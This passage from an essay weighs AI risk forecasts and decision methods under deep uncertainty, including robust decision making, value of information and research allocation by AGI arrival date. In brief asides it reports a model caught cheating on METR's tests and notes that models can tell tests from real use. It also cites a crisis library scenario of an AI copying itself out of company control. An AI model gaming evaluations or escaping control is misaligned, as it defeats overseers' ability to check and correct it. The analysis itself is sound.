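This averages ε/4 over all values of p between 0 and ε. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall in that range, so the average over all questions is ε²/4. The variance of d is also about ε²/4. After N questions, the perfect forecaster's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. A 95% chance of being ahead requires an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

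N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 11/ε²

Under the Brier rule, the mean difference is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N is about 8/ε². With ε at 1%, the answers are about 108,000 and 81,000 questions, far fewer than a hundred million or a trillion. Only about 1,000 of those questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest don't help tell the two forecasters apart. About 1,000 questions could therefore be enough if the tournament consisted entirely of such unlikely events. This estimate is rough, because only about five of the 1,000 events would happen.

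Writing 1,000 suitable questions would be hard but not impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute employee said that low-probability forecasts had received very little study and that the institute was working on a project to change this.

The method fails for much smaller risks. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would take about 11 million questions about events at least that rare, or 11 trillion questions of all kinds. Large exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the probability of that result under their forecasts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Detecting someone who says 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is one in a million would take about 30,000 events.

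So a track record can show that someone exaggerates at the 1% level, but it can't confirm that someone else's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate. This limit applies to confident dismissals of AI risk at least as much as to warnings. A track record also doesn't answer the objection that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to radically new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI risk forecasters to an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

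### What the numbers can still do

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also argue that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. Many people share that principle, and governments can use it to decide what to do when neither side has good evidence, but it doesn't show that restrictions would make extinction more likely.

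Forecasters can also reply that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements that numbers would reveal. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But if she had called herself an optimist without giving a number, listeners would not have known that she thought the risk was as high as 15%.

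People can also use numbers to turn a disagreement about the distant future into one they can test sooner. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and an adviser puts it at 20%. They then estimate the chance that an AI system will shut down a power grid within two years, and the official says 10% while the adviser says 80%. If the shutdown happens, the adviser will have given it eight times the probability that the official did. This wouldn't prove the adviser right about catastrophe, but it would give the official a good reason to listen to the adviser more carefully.

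Narayanan and Kapoor are comfortable with forecasts of nearer-term milestones. These happen often enough for forecasters to demonstrate skill, and mistakes about them usually do less harm. The milestones still need to be meaningful. On Metaculus, people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy. They would prefer forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending, although these are harder to define and measure.

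They also want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether these policies should also work well if the risk is high. It seems that they should, because a policy that is harmless when the risk is low may do very little when it is high.

### Two ways to state the same belief

Some of the disagreement in the tournament may come from how people report their beliefs. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes two conventions. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws or gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans ever cooperating with aliens would put the chance near zero under inside view norms, but might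 say 10, 20 or 30% under Knightian norms.

A conversation can fail when the speaker uses one convention and the listener assumes the other. In Ngo's example, one person gives a 90% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The listener assumes this number already allows for unknown flaws, decides nobody can predict the future that well, and never asks about the reasons. Ngo says his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong this way.

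He advises people to describe their models instead of giving a number. Even a listener who distrusts predictions can ask useful questions about the statement "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". Anyone who does give a number should say how much it allows for unknown flaws.

Knightian norms have problems too. Suppose someone gives extinction 30%, survival 30%, and possibilities they can't yet conceive of 40%. Ngo admits that people, including him, often add the unknown part to the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. Someone with these beliefs who thinks danger has to be proved would then report a 30% chance of extinction, while someone who thinks safety has to be proved would report 70%. Readers of a survey that asks for a single number can't tell whether these two people disagree about the risk or only about the burden of proof.

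As a reader pointed out in reply to Ngo, doubting a model lowers a person's estimate of the risk only if they have some other reason to feel reassured.

### Choosing without a single probability

A funder may have to act before anyone resolves these disagreements. Suppose a funder can support one of three AI safety projects. One helps only if AGI arrives early, one helps only if it arrives late, and a mixed project helps somewhat in both cases. The table gives invented payoffs. Regret is the difference between a project's payoff and the best payoff available for the same arrival date.

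| Project | Payoff if AGI is early | Payoff if AGI is late | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Late | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The funder chooses the mixed project under both maximin and minimax regret, neither of which uses probabilities. Under maximin, the funder chooses the project whose worst payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest.

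To maximise expected value, the funder needs to estimate p, the probability that AGI arrives early. The early project is worth 10p on average, the late project 8(1 − p), and the mixed project 5. The late project is best when p is below 37.5%, the mixed project when p is between 37.5% and 50%, and the early project when p is above 50%.

A funder can also use a range of probabilities. If all the plausible values of p lie between 10 and 30%, the late project is best whichever value is right. If the range runs from 20 to 60%, each project is best for some values of p. A cautious funder could then compare each project's lowest expected payoff in that range, which is 2 for the early project, 3.2 for the late one and 5 for the mixed one.

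Maximin and minimax regret can both lead to strange choices. If the mixed project paid only 1 in each case, a funder using maximin would still choose it, even though at least one of the other projects would have an expected payoff of 4.4 or more for any value of p.

Adding an option that the funder rejects can change which of the other options minimax regret favours. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that produces 20 units of benefit if AGI is early and 10 units of harm if it is late. The largest regrets become 10 for the early project, 20 for the late one, 15 for the mixed one and 18 for the crash programme. The funder now prefers the early project to the mixed one, even though neither has changed.

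### Robust decision making

Analysts using RAND's method, robust decision making, look for plans that work acceptably across many possible futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then choosing a plan.

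The process has four steps. First, the people making the decision define their goals, options and uncertainties. Second, analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions. Third, they use statistics to find what the failures have in common. Finally, everyone compares the costs and benefits of fixing the weaknesses, and repeats the process if the fixes suggest new plans.

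RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted a failure whenever its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. High costs came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching underground supplies, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency checked its supplies every five years and acted on any large gap, the plan failed in about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded recycling and storage early, which failed in 25.

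The agency's customers could support this plan without agreeing about climate change. A probability would have helped in deciding how much to spend on the last 25 failures, but it wasn't needed to find the plan's main weakness.

A second case shows how a prediction can depend on a hidden assumption. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated it would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied this assumption and 16 others, and found that the programme would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. If the agencies had assumed almost any other level of compensation, they would have concluded that the programme saved money.

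The same approach shows when disagreement about extinction from AI matters. Suppose extinction would do 1,000 units of harm, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs 2 units, it is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 2%, so the median AI expert in the tournament would support it but the median superforecaster would not. If it costs 0.2 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and even an expert whose estimate is at the 25th percentile would support it. A group whose estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore be split over an expensive measure but broadly support a cheap one.

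This calculation still assumes that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what difference an intervention makes, and that they can't learn this from a probability of doom.

### Using these methods for AI policy

Several authors have recommended this approach for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early, increase their response when needed, and adapt quickly to new conditions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes. Their strategy isn't meant to win a race to AGI or to slow AI down. Both works favour robust policies, but choosing among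 specific policies still requires testing them against different futures.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a more concrete proposal. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and organisations could lose a financial bond if they failed to act as promised.

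The registry would extend if-then commitments beyond single companies, so organisations would know what to expect from one another. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When participants didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to participants no longer expecting others to contribute, and published plans might help restore that expectation.

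Companies have reasons to resist the proposal, as Mengesha acknowledges. They would pay for the preparations while everyone shared the benefits, and vague plans leave them more room to negotiate. The proposal also lacks a model for testing which plans work best. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suggests building one for AI governance groups, and its author knew of nobody doing this yet.

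The greatest difficulty will probably be finding an adequate model. Robust decision making can work without agreed probabilities, but it requires a way to calculate each policy's results. The water agency could model rainfall and demand, but no one has a comparable model of how people might lose control of advanced AI. Running a bad model 10,000 times won't correct its mistakes. In his 2025 paper *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert recommends using several different models, which would help if their errors differ. But the LessWrong proposal warns that if many groups adapt the same base model, they may all miss the same danger.

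For now, the method seems better suited to narrower questions with familiar causes. One example from the LessWrong proposal is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that stops exports of computer chips. Chip stockpiles, production elsewhere and the time needed to build new factories are much easier to estimate than the chance of extinction.

### Whether these rules avoid probabilities

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends a rule called robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

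In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss two challenges to this rule. The rule may rely on hidden probabilities, and its supporters need a reason to settle for "good enough" instead of trying to do as well as possible.

The funder's three projects illustrate both problems. If the funder needs a payoff of at least 4, only the mixed project succeeds whether AGI is early or late. If the funder needs at least 6, the mixed project always fails, and the early and late projects each succeed in one case. The choice therefore depends on the threshold, which someone has to justify.

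The tie at 6 also disappears if the funder divides "late" into the 2040s and the 2050s. The late project then succeeds in two circumstances and the early project in only one, although nothing about AI has changed. Counting each circumstance equally is much like assigning them equal probabilities. The water agency's results have the same weakness. If analysts had added 200 wetter futures in which the plan succeeded, its failure rate would have fallen from 60% to 30%.

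Mogensen and Thorstad respond to these challenges by looking for support for the rule in decision theory and voting theory, and they use what they find to choose among versions of the rule. The problem is also less serious if people use robust decision making to improve their plans rather than as a final test of which plan is right. For example, learning that three conditions together cause the water plan's high costs is useful however many wet futures the analysts include.

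In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves raises a deeper difficulty, which is that people should care about the consequences of their actions but cannot predict most of them. She distinguishes simple sources of this problem from complex ones. In a simple case, such as leaving home a minute later, there is no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones. She argues that such cases are not a problem, because people can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out.

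Complex cases are harder because there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Funding the training of AI safety researchers could prevent accidents, but some of the researchers may join AI companies and help them build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a funder can only say that the programme's expected effect, compared with doing nothing, lies somewhere between a loss of 2 and a gain of 3. The programme is a bad choice if the funder compares worst expected effects, because doing nothing guarantees 0. It is a good choice if the funder wants to minimise regret, since going ahead could lose 2 but refusing could miss a gain of 3. Finding out where the trained researchers go to work would help this funder more than a better decision rule.

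## When an uncertain question is worth studying

A funder who can't decide which AI project to support may be able to pay for more research first. Whether the research is worth the money depends on how the funder would use the findings. People gain nothing by studying a question if they would make the same choice whatever they learned, even if they are deeply uncertain about the answer.

### What information is worth

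The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Ronald Howard showed how to calculate it in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. No real study can do better than that, so a study of that quantity is worth at most what someone should be willing to pay the clairvoyant.

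In the earlier example, a funder chooses between an early project (which pays 10 if AGI arrives early), a late project (8 if it arrives late) and a mixed project (5 either way). If early arrival has a 30% chance, the projects are worth 3, 5.6 and 5 on average, so the funder picks the late one. If the funder knew in advance whether AGI would arrive early or late, it could pick the right project every time, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.6 − 5.6 = 3.0.

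Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose one gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether AGI is coming early or late. Its result will be "early" with probability 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 40%. That result raises the chance of early arrival to 0.225/0.40, or 56%, and the funder switches to the early project, which is now worth 5.625. A "late" result lowers the chance to 12.5%, and the late project is then worth 7. The funder's expected value with the study is 0.4 × 5.625 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.45, which is 0.85 more than without it.

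If early arrival has only a 2% chance, the same study is worth nothing, because even an "early" result would raise the chance to just under 6%, and the late project would still be the best choice by a wide margin.

| Chance of early arrival | Best choice without study | Value of perfect information | Value of a study that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Late (7.84) | 0.20 | 0 |
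| 10% | Late (7.2) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | Late (6.4) | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 30% | Late (5.6) | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | Early or mixed (5.0) | 4.0 | 1.75 |
| 70% | Early (7.0) | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | Early (9.0) | 0.8 | 0 |

This study helps only a funder who starts with a probability of early arrival between about 17% and 75%. Its value also depends heavily on its accuracy. At a 30% chance of early arrival, a study that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.06, about a fourteenth as much as one that is right 75% of the time.

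Howard's example shows that the value of resolving an uncertainty isn't proportional to its width. A company is bidding for a contract that could cost it anything from zero to $96,000, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from zero to $192,000. The company's best bid is $120,000, for an expected profit of $27,000. Learning its own cost in advance would add $1,000 to the expected profit. Learning the rival bid would add $27,000, although its range is only twice as wide, because the rival bid decides whether the company wins the contract.

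Estimates of AI timelines span decades, but narrowing that range is of little use to someone whose plans would be the same for 2030 as for 2050. Resolving a much smaller uncertainty, such as whether a particular safety test works, could be more useful.

The answer also has to come in time. If waiting for the study cut every project's payoff by 15%, the funder's average payoff would fall from 6.45 to 5.48, less than the 5.6 it could get by choosing immediately. An uncertain question is therefore worth studying when the result could change a decision, would arrive before the decision has to be made, and would be worth more than the study costs.

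### When free information can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that information which costs nothing never lowers expected value. Write P(e) for the probability of result e and V(a | e) for the expected value of action a after that result. Someone who ignores the study has to choose one action for every result, and someone who uses it can choose a different action for each:

maxₐ Σ P(e) V(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) maxₐ V(a | e)

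The right-hand side can't be smaller, because a person who sees the result is still free to take the action they would have chosen without it. It is larger whenever some result would make them strictly prefer another action. Frank Ramsey proved this decades before Good in an unpublished note, which later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

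The proof assumes that people maximise expected value and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that studying a question doesn't change the answer, which may not hold for AI forecasts. If a government publishes a study concluding that AGI is close, companies may speed up to beat their rivals and AGI may come sooner, so the forecast would have a drawback even if it were free to produce.

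Good's result can also fail for people who use a range of probabilities, as Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed in 2008. Suppose the funder is sure that early and late arrival are equally likely, and the mixed project pays only 4. The early project is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 5. Someone then offers the funder a free study whose accuracy could be anywhere from 10 to 90%. After either an "early" or a "late" result, the chance of early arrival could also be anywhere from 10 to 90%.

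If the funder compares each project's lowest expected payoff, the early project now scores 1, the late one 0.8 and the mixed one 4. The funder will therefore choose the mixed project whatever the study's result. Reading a free study has cut the payoff from 5 to 4, so a funder who expects this would pay up to 1 to avoid reading it.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele find two ideas compelling, that rational people may have imprecise beliefs and that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. They show that these ideas conflict under the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs. The conflict depends largely on how someone handles a series of decisions. A funder who commits in advance to the early project, regardless of the result, still expects 5, but must override the cautious rule to keep that commitment once the result is in.

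The problem in this example is that a funder of AI research doesn't know how reliable the study is. If the funder knew it was right 75% of the time, the problem would disappear, so a funder has good reason to check a forecaster's methods and record before commissioning a forecast.

### Studying dates and studying safety

Whether a study of AI timelines could change a decision depends on who is deciding. Someone choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI policy may well choose differently if AGI is likely within three years. A government deciding whether to require incident reports probably shouldn't base its decision on timelines, since the reports are useful whether or not AGI is close.

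Timeline studies also need to change probabilities substantially. The study in the funder's example triples the odds of early arrival when its result is "early", and little evidence about AI does that. METR's report on Anthropic may be the closest recent case. After the report, Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 rose from a reported 23% to at least 35%. His odds rose by a factor of at least 1.8, which corresponds to a study that is right about 64% of the time. METR examined how fast AI research was going inside one company, so measuring present systems may improve timeline forecasts more than further work on forecasting models.

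Research on making AI safe can be worthwhile at much lower probabilities. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system does 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that prevents the harm costs 4. The expected harm is 2, less than the cost of the safeguard, so the company that built the system would release it without the safeguard.

Now suppose researchers develop a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The company adds the safeguard only to the 11.6% of systems that the test flags, so the safeguard costs an average of 0.46 per system. Dangerous systems that the test misses add another 0.20. The total is 0.66 instead of 2, so the test is worth about 1.3 per system. The test is valuable even though the chance of danger is only 2%, the same as the chance of early arrival that made the funder's study worthless, because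 the harm is so much larger than the cost of preventing it.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can gain from such research too. If the company thought the risk was 5%, then without the test it would use the safeguard every time, at a cost of 4. The test would cut the average cost to 1.06, mainly because the company could leave the safeguard off most systems.

All this assumes that the test works. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, and if dangerous systems behaved well enough during the test to be flagged only 10% of the time, the same rate as safe ones, the test would have no value. Safety research can also produce the safeguard itself, which gives the company a new option, and the value of information doesn't include that benefit.

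### Taking a poor forecasting record seriously

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky argues that even a mediocre forecasting record is enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century. He is responding to people who doubt that anyone can say anything useful about the distant future. They accept that studying it could be valuable in principle, but conclude that we should work on reducing suffering today instead.

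Karnofsky distinguishes overconfidence from a lack of foresight. *The Year 2000*, a work of futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, shows the difference. Muehlhauser interprets its forecasts as expressing 90 to 95% confidence, but graders judged about 45% of them accurate. That is terrible calibration, but a reader who halved the stated confidence would still have learned something from the book.

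The science-fiction writers' most relevant predictions are the ones the graders rated difficult. Of these, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, ignoring the ambiguous ones, and Heinlein got one of 17. Karnofsky argues that AI forecasts deserve attention whether they are as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. If we treat those records as rough probabilities, a forecast of transformative AI has a 48% chance of being right at Asimov's rate and a 6% chance at Heinlein's.

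The safety test was worth running at a 2% chance, so his inference holds even at Heinlein's hit rate of about 6% when research is cheap and the possible harm is large. It doesn't hold for every kind of study, since the funder's timeline study was worthless at 10%. A 6% chance also wouldn't justify an expensive policy unless the harm it prevented was many times its cost. A hit rate also averages over very different predictions, so one correct answer out of 17, on subjects such as space travel, is a weak basis for any probability about AI, including a low one.

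### Garfinkel's case for examining the arguments

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel told an effective altruism conference that the published arguments for working on AI were not decisive. He agreed that AI would probably transform the world but said this was not enough reason to work on it. An Englishman who foresaw the industrial revolution in 1780 could have done little to make it go well for people today. Garfinkel argued that people also need leverage, meaning a chance to influence an outcome that is still undecided and will have lasting effects.

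Garfinkel examined three ways work on AI might have such leverage. AI could cause a war between great powers, but he thought researchers had studied this too little to know how worried to be, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. Early decisions about AI could become permanent, but few past decisions have lasted for centuries, and people could rarely have predicted which would turn out well. Accidents with AI systems could derail civilisation, but most of the writing on this came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays.

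He found the accident scenarios hard to connect to real AI research. In the standard story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, and then someone gives it a badly worded goal. In practice, developers usually give a system feedback on its behaviour while it gradually becomes more capable. They have also trained systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so the subtlety of human preferences may not be impossible to overcome.

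Even so, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field. He knew of no other cause with a decisive argument for improving the distant future, and he thought fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with that aim. Two years later, 80,000 Hours (2020) wrote that he still supported expanding the field.

He also thought that examining the case for AI work might be especially valuable, because the conclusion could influence donations for years. To use invented figures, suppose donors plan to give $100 million to AI safety, which has an even chance of doing three times as much good per dollar as their next-best cause and an even chance of doing none. On average, it does 1.5 times as much good, so they should fund it. If they could learn the truth first, they could switch to the next-best cause whenever AI safety did no good, which would raise the average to 2. That gain is worth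 as much as another $50 million for the next-best cause, so spending $1 million for a 2% chance of settling the question would just break even.

Garfinkel warned that a community could stay interested in AI while changing its reasons, and admitted that his own main worry had shifted from accidents to instability. Such a change may come from motivated reasoning or from learning. People can more easily tell which it is if they write down beforehand what would make them devote fewer resources to AI.

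Garfinkel complained that sceptics rarely engaged in detail. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* agreed, saying that the field had no good critics. That is less true now that Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have published the kind of point-by-point criticism he asked for.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

A value-of-information calculation can go badly wrong when it multiplies a very small probability by a very large benefit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over $10. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number so large that refusing seems to have the worse expected result.

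Karnofsky wrote *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run. He compares a weakly supported estimate to a high rating from a few reviewers. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, each worth 3.66 stars, to every beer's score. Three five-star reviews then produce a score of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

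The same idea works for good deeds. Suppose experience has taught you that the value of an action is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for GiveWell. It is an average of 0 and X, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

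(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is therefore worth 0.5 after the adjustment, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the reason to pay the mugger weakens as the threat grows.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2 and would keep rising with X. The second is that the value of actions follows a normal distribution, which makes extraordinary actions almost impossible. The chance of an action 10 standard deviations above average is less than one in 10²². Eradicating smallpox was probably much further above the average good deed than would be plausible under that distribution. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions about such cases more than the formula.

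Most probabilities in the debate about AI are far larger than the mugger's. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Tiny probabilities appear when people estimate what one donation can achieve. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight people now alive on average, and one that lowers it by one in a trillion saves 0.008. Nobody can tell which of these effects a donation would have, so Karnofsky's objection applies fully to anyone who says that "any imaginable probability of success" makes such charities the best.

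But a weakly supported estimate can also be a reason for more study. In Karnofsky's model, an action with an estimated value of 10 and an error of 10 is worth 0.1. If better evidence cut the error to 1 and the estimate stayed at 10, the action would be worth 5. The estimate would more likely fall, and the donor could then drop the idea, having spent only what it took to check it. An unexamined argument might have the same 50% chance of coming out in your favour as a fair coin, but you can investigate the argument before you bet.

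### Premature research and better uses of the effort

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point is that the danger, if it ever comes, is so far away that working on it now would be premature. Garfinkel replies that nobody can be that confident about the timing, and that it would be hard to put the chance of dramatic developments within 30 years below 1%.

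That reply is incomplete, because a small chance of early arrival doesn't show that early research will be useful. Someone who studied aircraft safety before there were aircraft might have solved the wrong problems. Ng's objection was stronger in 2018, when safety researchers had to imagine most of the systems they worried about. METR has since caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, so researchers can study at least that kind of misbehaviour directly. They still can't be sure that what they learn will apply to much more capable systems, which affects when each kind of research is best done.

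A study can also pass every test and still be a poor use of money. One that costs 0.5 and gains the funder 0.85 looks worthwhile, but it isn't if another study at the same price would gain 2. The funder should compare it with the best thing the same people could do instead, which might be malaria research or a different question about AI. Garfinkel's point about neglect matters here because the next study is more likely to find something new when fewer than a hundred people work on a problem than when thousands do.

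### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

Critics can accept the theory and still deny that forecasting passes the test in practice. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimates that funders linked to the movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. The post credits other grants with lifting families out of poverty and freeing hens from cages, but cites no comparable case in which forecasting demonstrably improved a decision. It describes forecasting as a tool without a clear problem to solve, popular mainly because it is fun and feels productive.

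The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in the comments that forecasts had informed some very important decisions, but that he couldn't publish much of the evidence because of confidentiality. He pointed out that people choose careers partly on the basis of AI timelines, and compared his institute to think tanks, whose effects are also hard to measure. The critic answered that it is difficult to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it.

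The disagreement is about how much forecasts improve decisions. If forecasts made $10 billion of spending on AI policy 1% more effective, they would repay the $100 million. But the 1% is a guess, and the critic distrusts any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a big number. Another commenter, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science, suggested that organisations could replace the guess with a measurement by tracking which parts of their budgets rely on forecasts and how much the forecasts change what they do. She expected most organisations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them.

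The chief executive's evidence about careers shows that forecasts influence people, but not that they help them. Dropping out of university because of a forecast could help or harm a student, depending on how good the forecast was, and forecasters have often been wrong about AI in both directions.

The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, argues in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that officials don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and that numbers help them by exposing hidden disagreements. The funder's example supports the first claim, because raising the chance of early arrival from 30% to 32% doesn't change which project to fund. The late project remains the best choice until the chance reaches 37.5%. But if two colleagues discover that one puts the chance at 20% and the other at 60%, they learn why they want different projects.

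Forecasting can also take little work. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* had spent 18 hours setting up a forecasting survey for 2026, helpers had spent perhaps 20 to 60 more, and the reader called the decision to run it "borderline". A multimillion-dollar forecasting platform has to improve far more decisions to be worth funding. Before paying for a forecast, a funder can ask the people who will use it what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the money should go elsewhere.

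## Dividing research among early and late arrival dates

A funder that has learned as much as it can about when AGI will arrive still has to divide its money between work that helps only if AGI comes soon and work that helps only if it comes late. The funder in the earlier examples chose one project, but a government, a foundation or a whole research field can support several at once. How much money each kind of work should get depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in the relevant period and on how much extra work would help if it did.

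### Weighting dates by leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second factor leverage. The weight of a period is then

weight = probability of arrival in the period × leverage if AGI arrives then

The table applies this to Ord's split of Kokotajlo's March forecast by US presidential term. Each column after the first gives a period's share of the total weight.

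| Arrival | Equal leverage | Current term has double leverage | Current term has triple leverage | Terms after 2037 have double leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 44% | 54% | 23% |
| Next term (2029 to 2033) | 35% | 27% | 22% | 28% |
| The one after (2033 to 2037) | 13% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| All later terms | 24% | 19% | 15% | 39% |

If all terms have equal leverage, the next term ranks first. The current term ranks above it if early work has more than 1.25 times the leverage (35 ÷ 28). Doubling the leverage of the distant terms puts them first. Since the March forecast, Lifland and colleagues have raised the chance of TED-AI before 2028 to between 35 and 65%. That change alone would put the current term level with the next one or ahead of it.

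These weights show where the next unit of work should go, not how to divide the whole budget. As money shifts towards research for early arrival, the best projects there become fully funded and further work achieves less.

### Arguments about leverage

The usual argument for focusing research on early arrival is that if AGI comes within two years, governments will have spent little on safety and few people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher makes more difference. Early arrival may also be more dangerous. AI can get better faster by improving its own software than by waiting for new chip factories, and Forethought expects the software improvements to come first. Institutions would then have less time to react, leaving more of the risk for researchers to remove.

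People who work on AI safety are also likely to have more influence if AI arrives early, because many of them work for or with today's leading companies. They would probably have less access to a government project in 2035, and less still to a Chinese company in 2045.

Late arrival gives people time to build up resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. If that continued, its resources would be 2.1 to 6 times their 2027 level by 2035, and 5.6 to about 55 times that level by 2045. Few movements grow that steadily for 18 years, and this one could shrink or drift from its aims. Governments and other funders would also have longer to notice the problem, which would leave fewer great opportunities for anyone else.

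In his article for Forethought, Ord adds that if AGI arrived late, the world would be different by then. By 2035 a financial crash may have wiped out the present leaders in AI. American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply of chips. Unemployment above 10% could lead voters to demand regulation that looks impossible now. Ord concludes that people should be less eager to tailor their work to today's companies and officials, or to compromise their principles to please them. He also advises against statements that would discredit the field if AGI took another decade.

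The note on leverage points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future goes well, which both sides tend to leave out. Its two authors separately guessed the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and not going wrong when those people reflect on their values or combine them. They then multiplied the four chances.

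| Full automation of AI research | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

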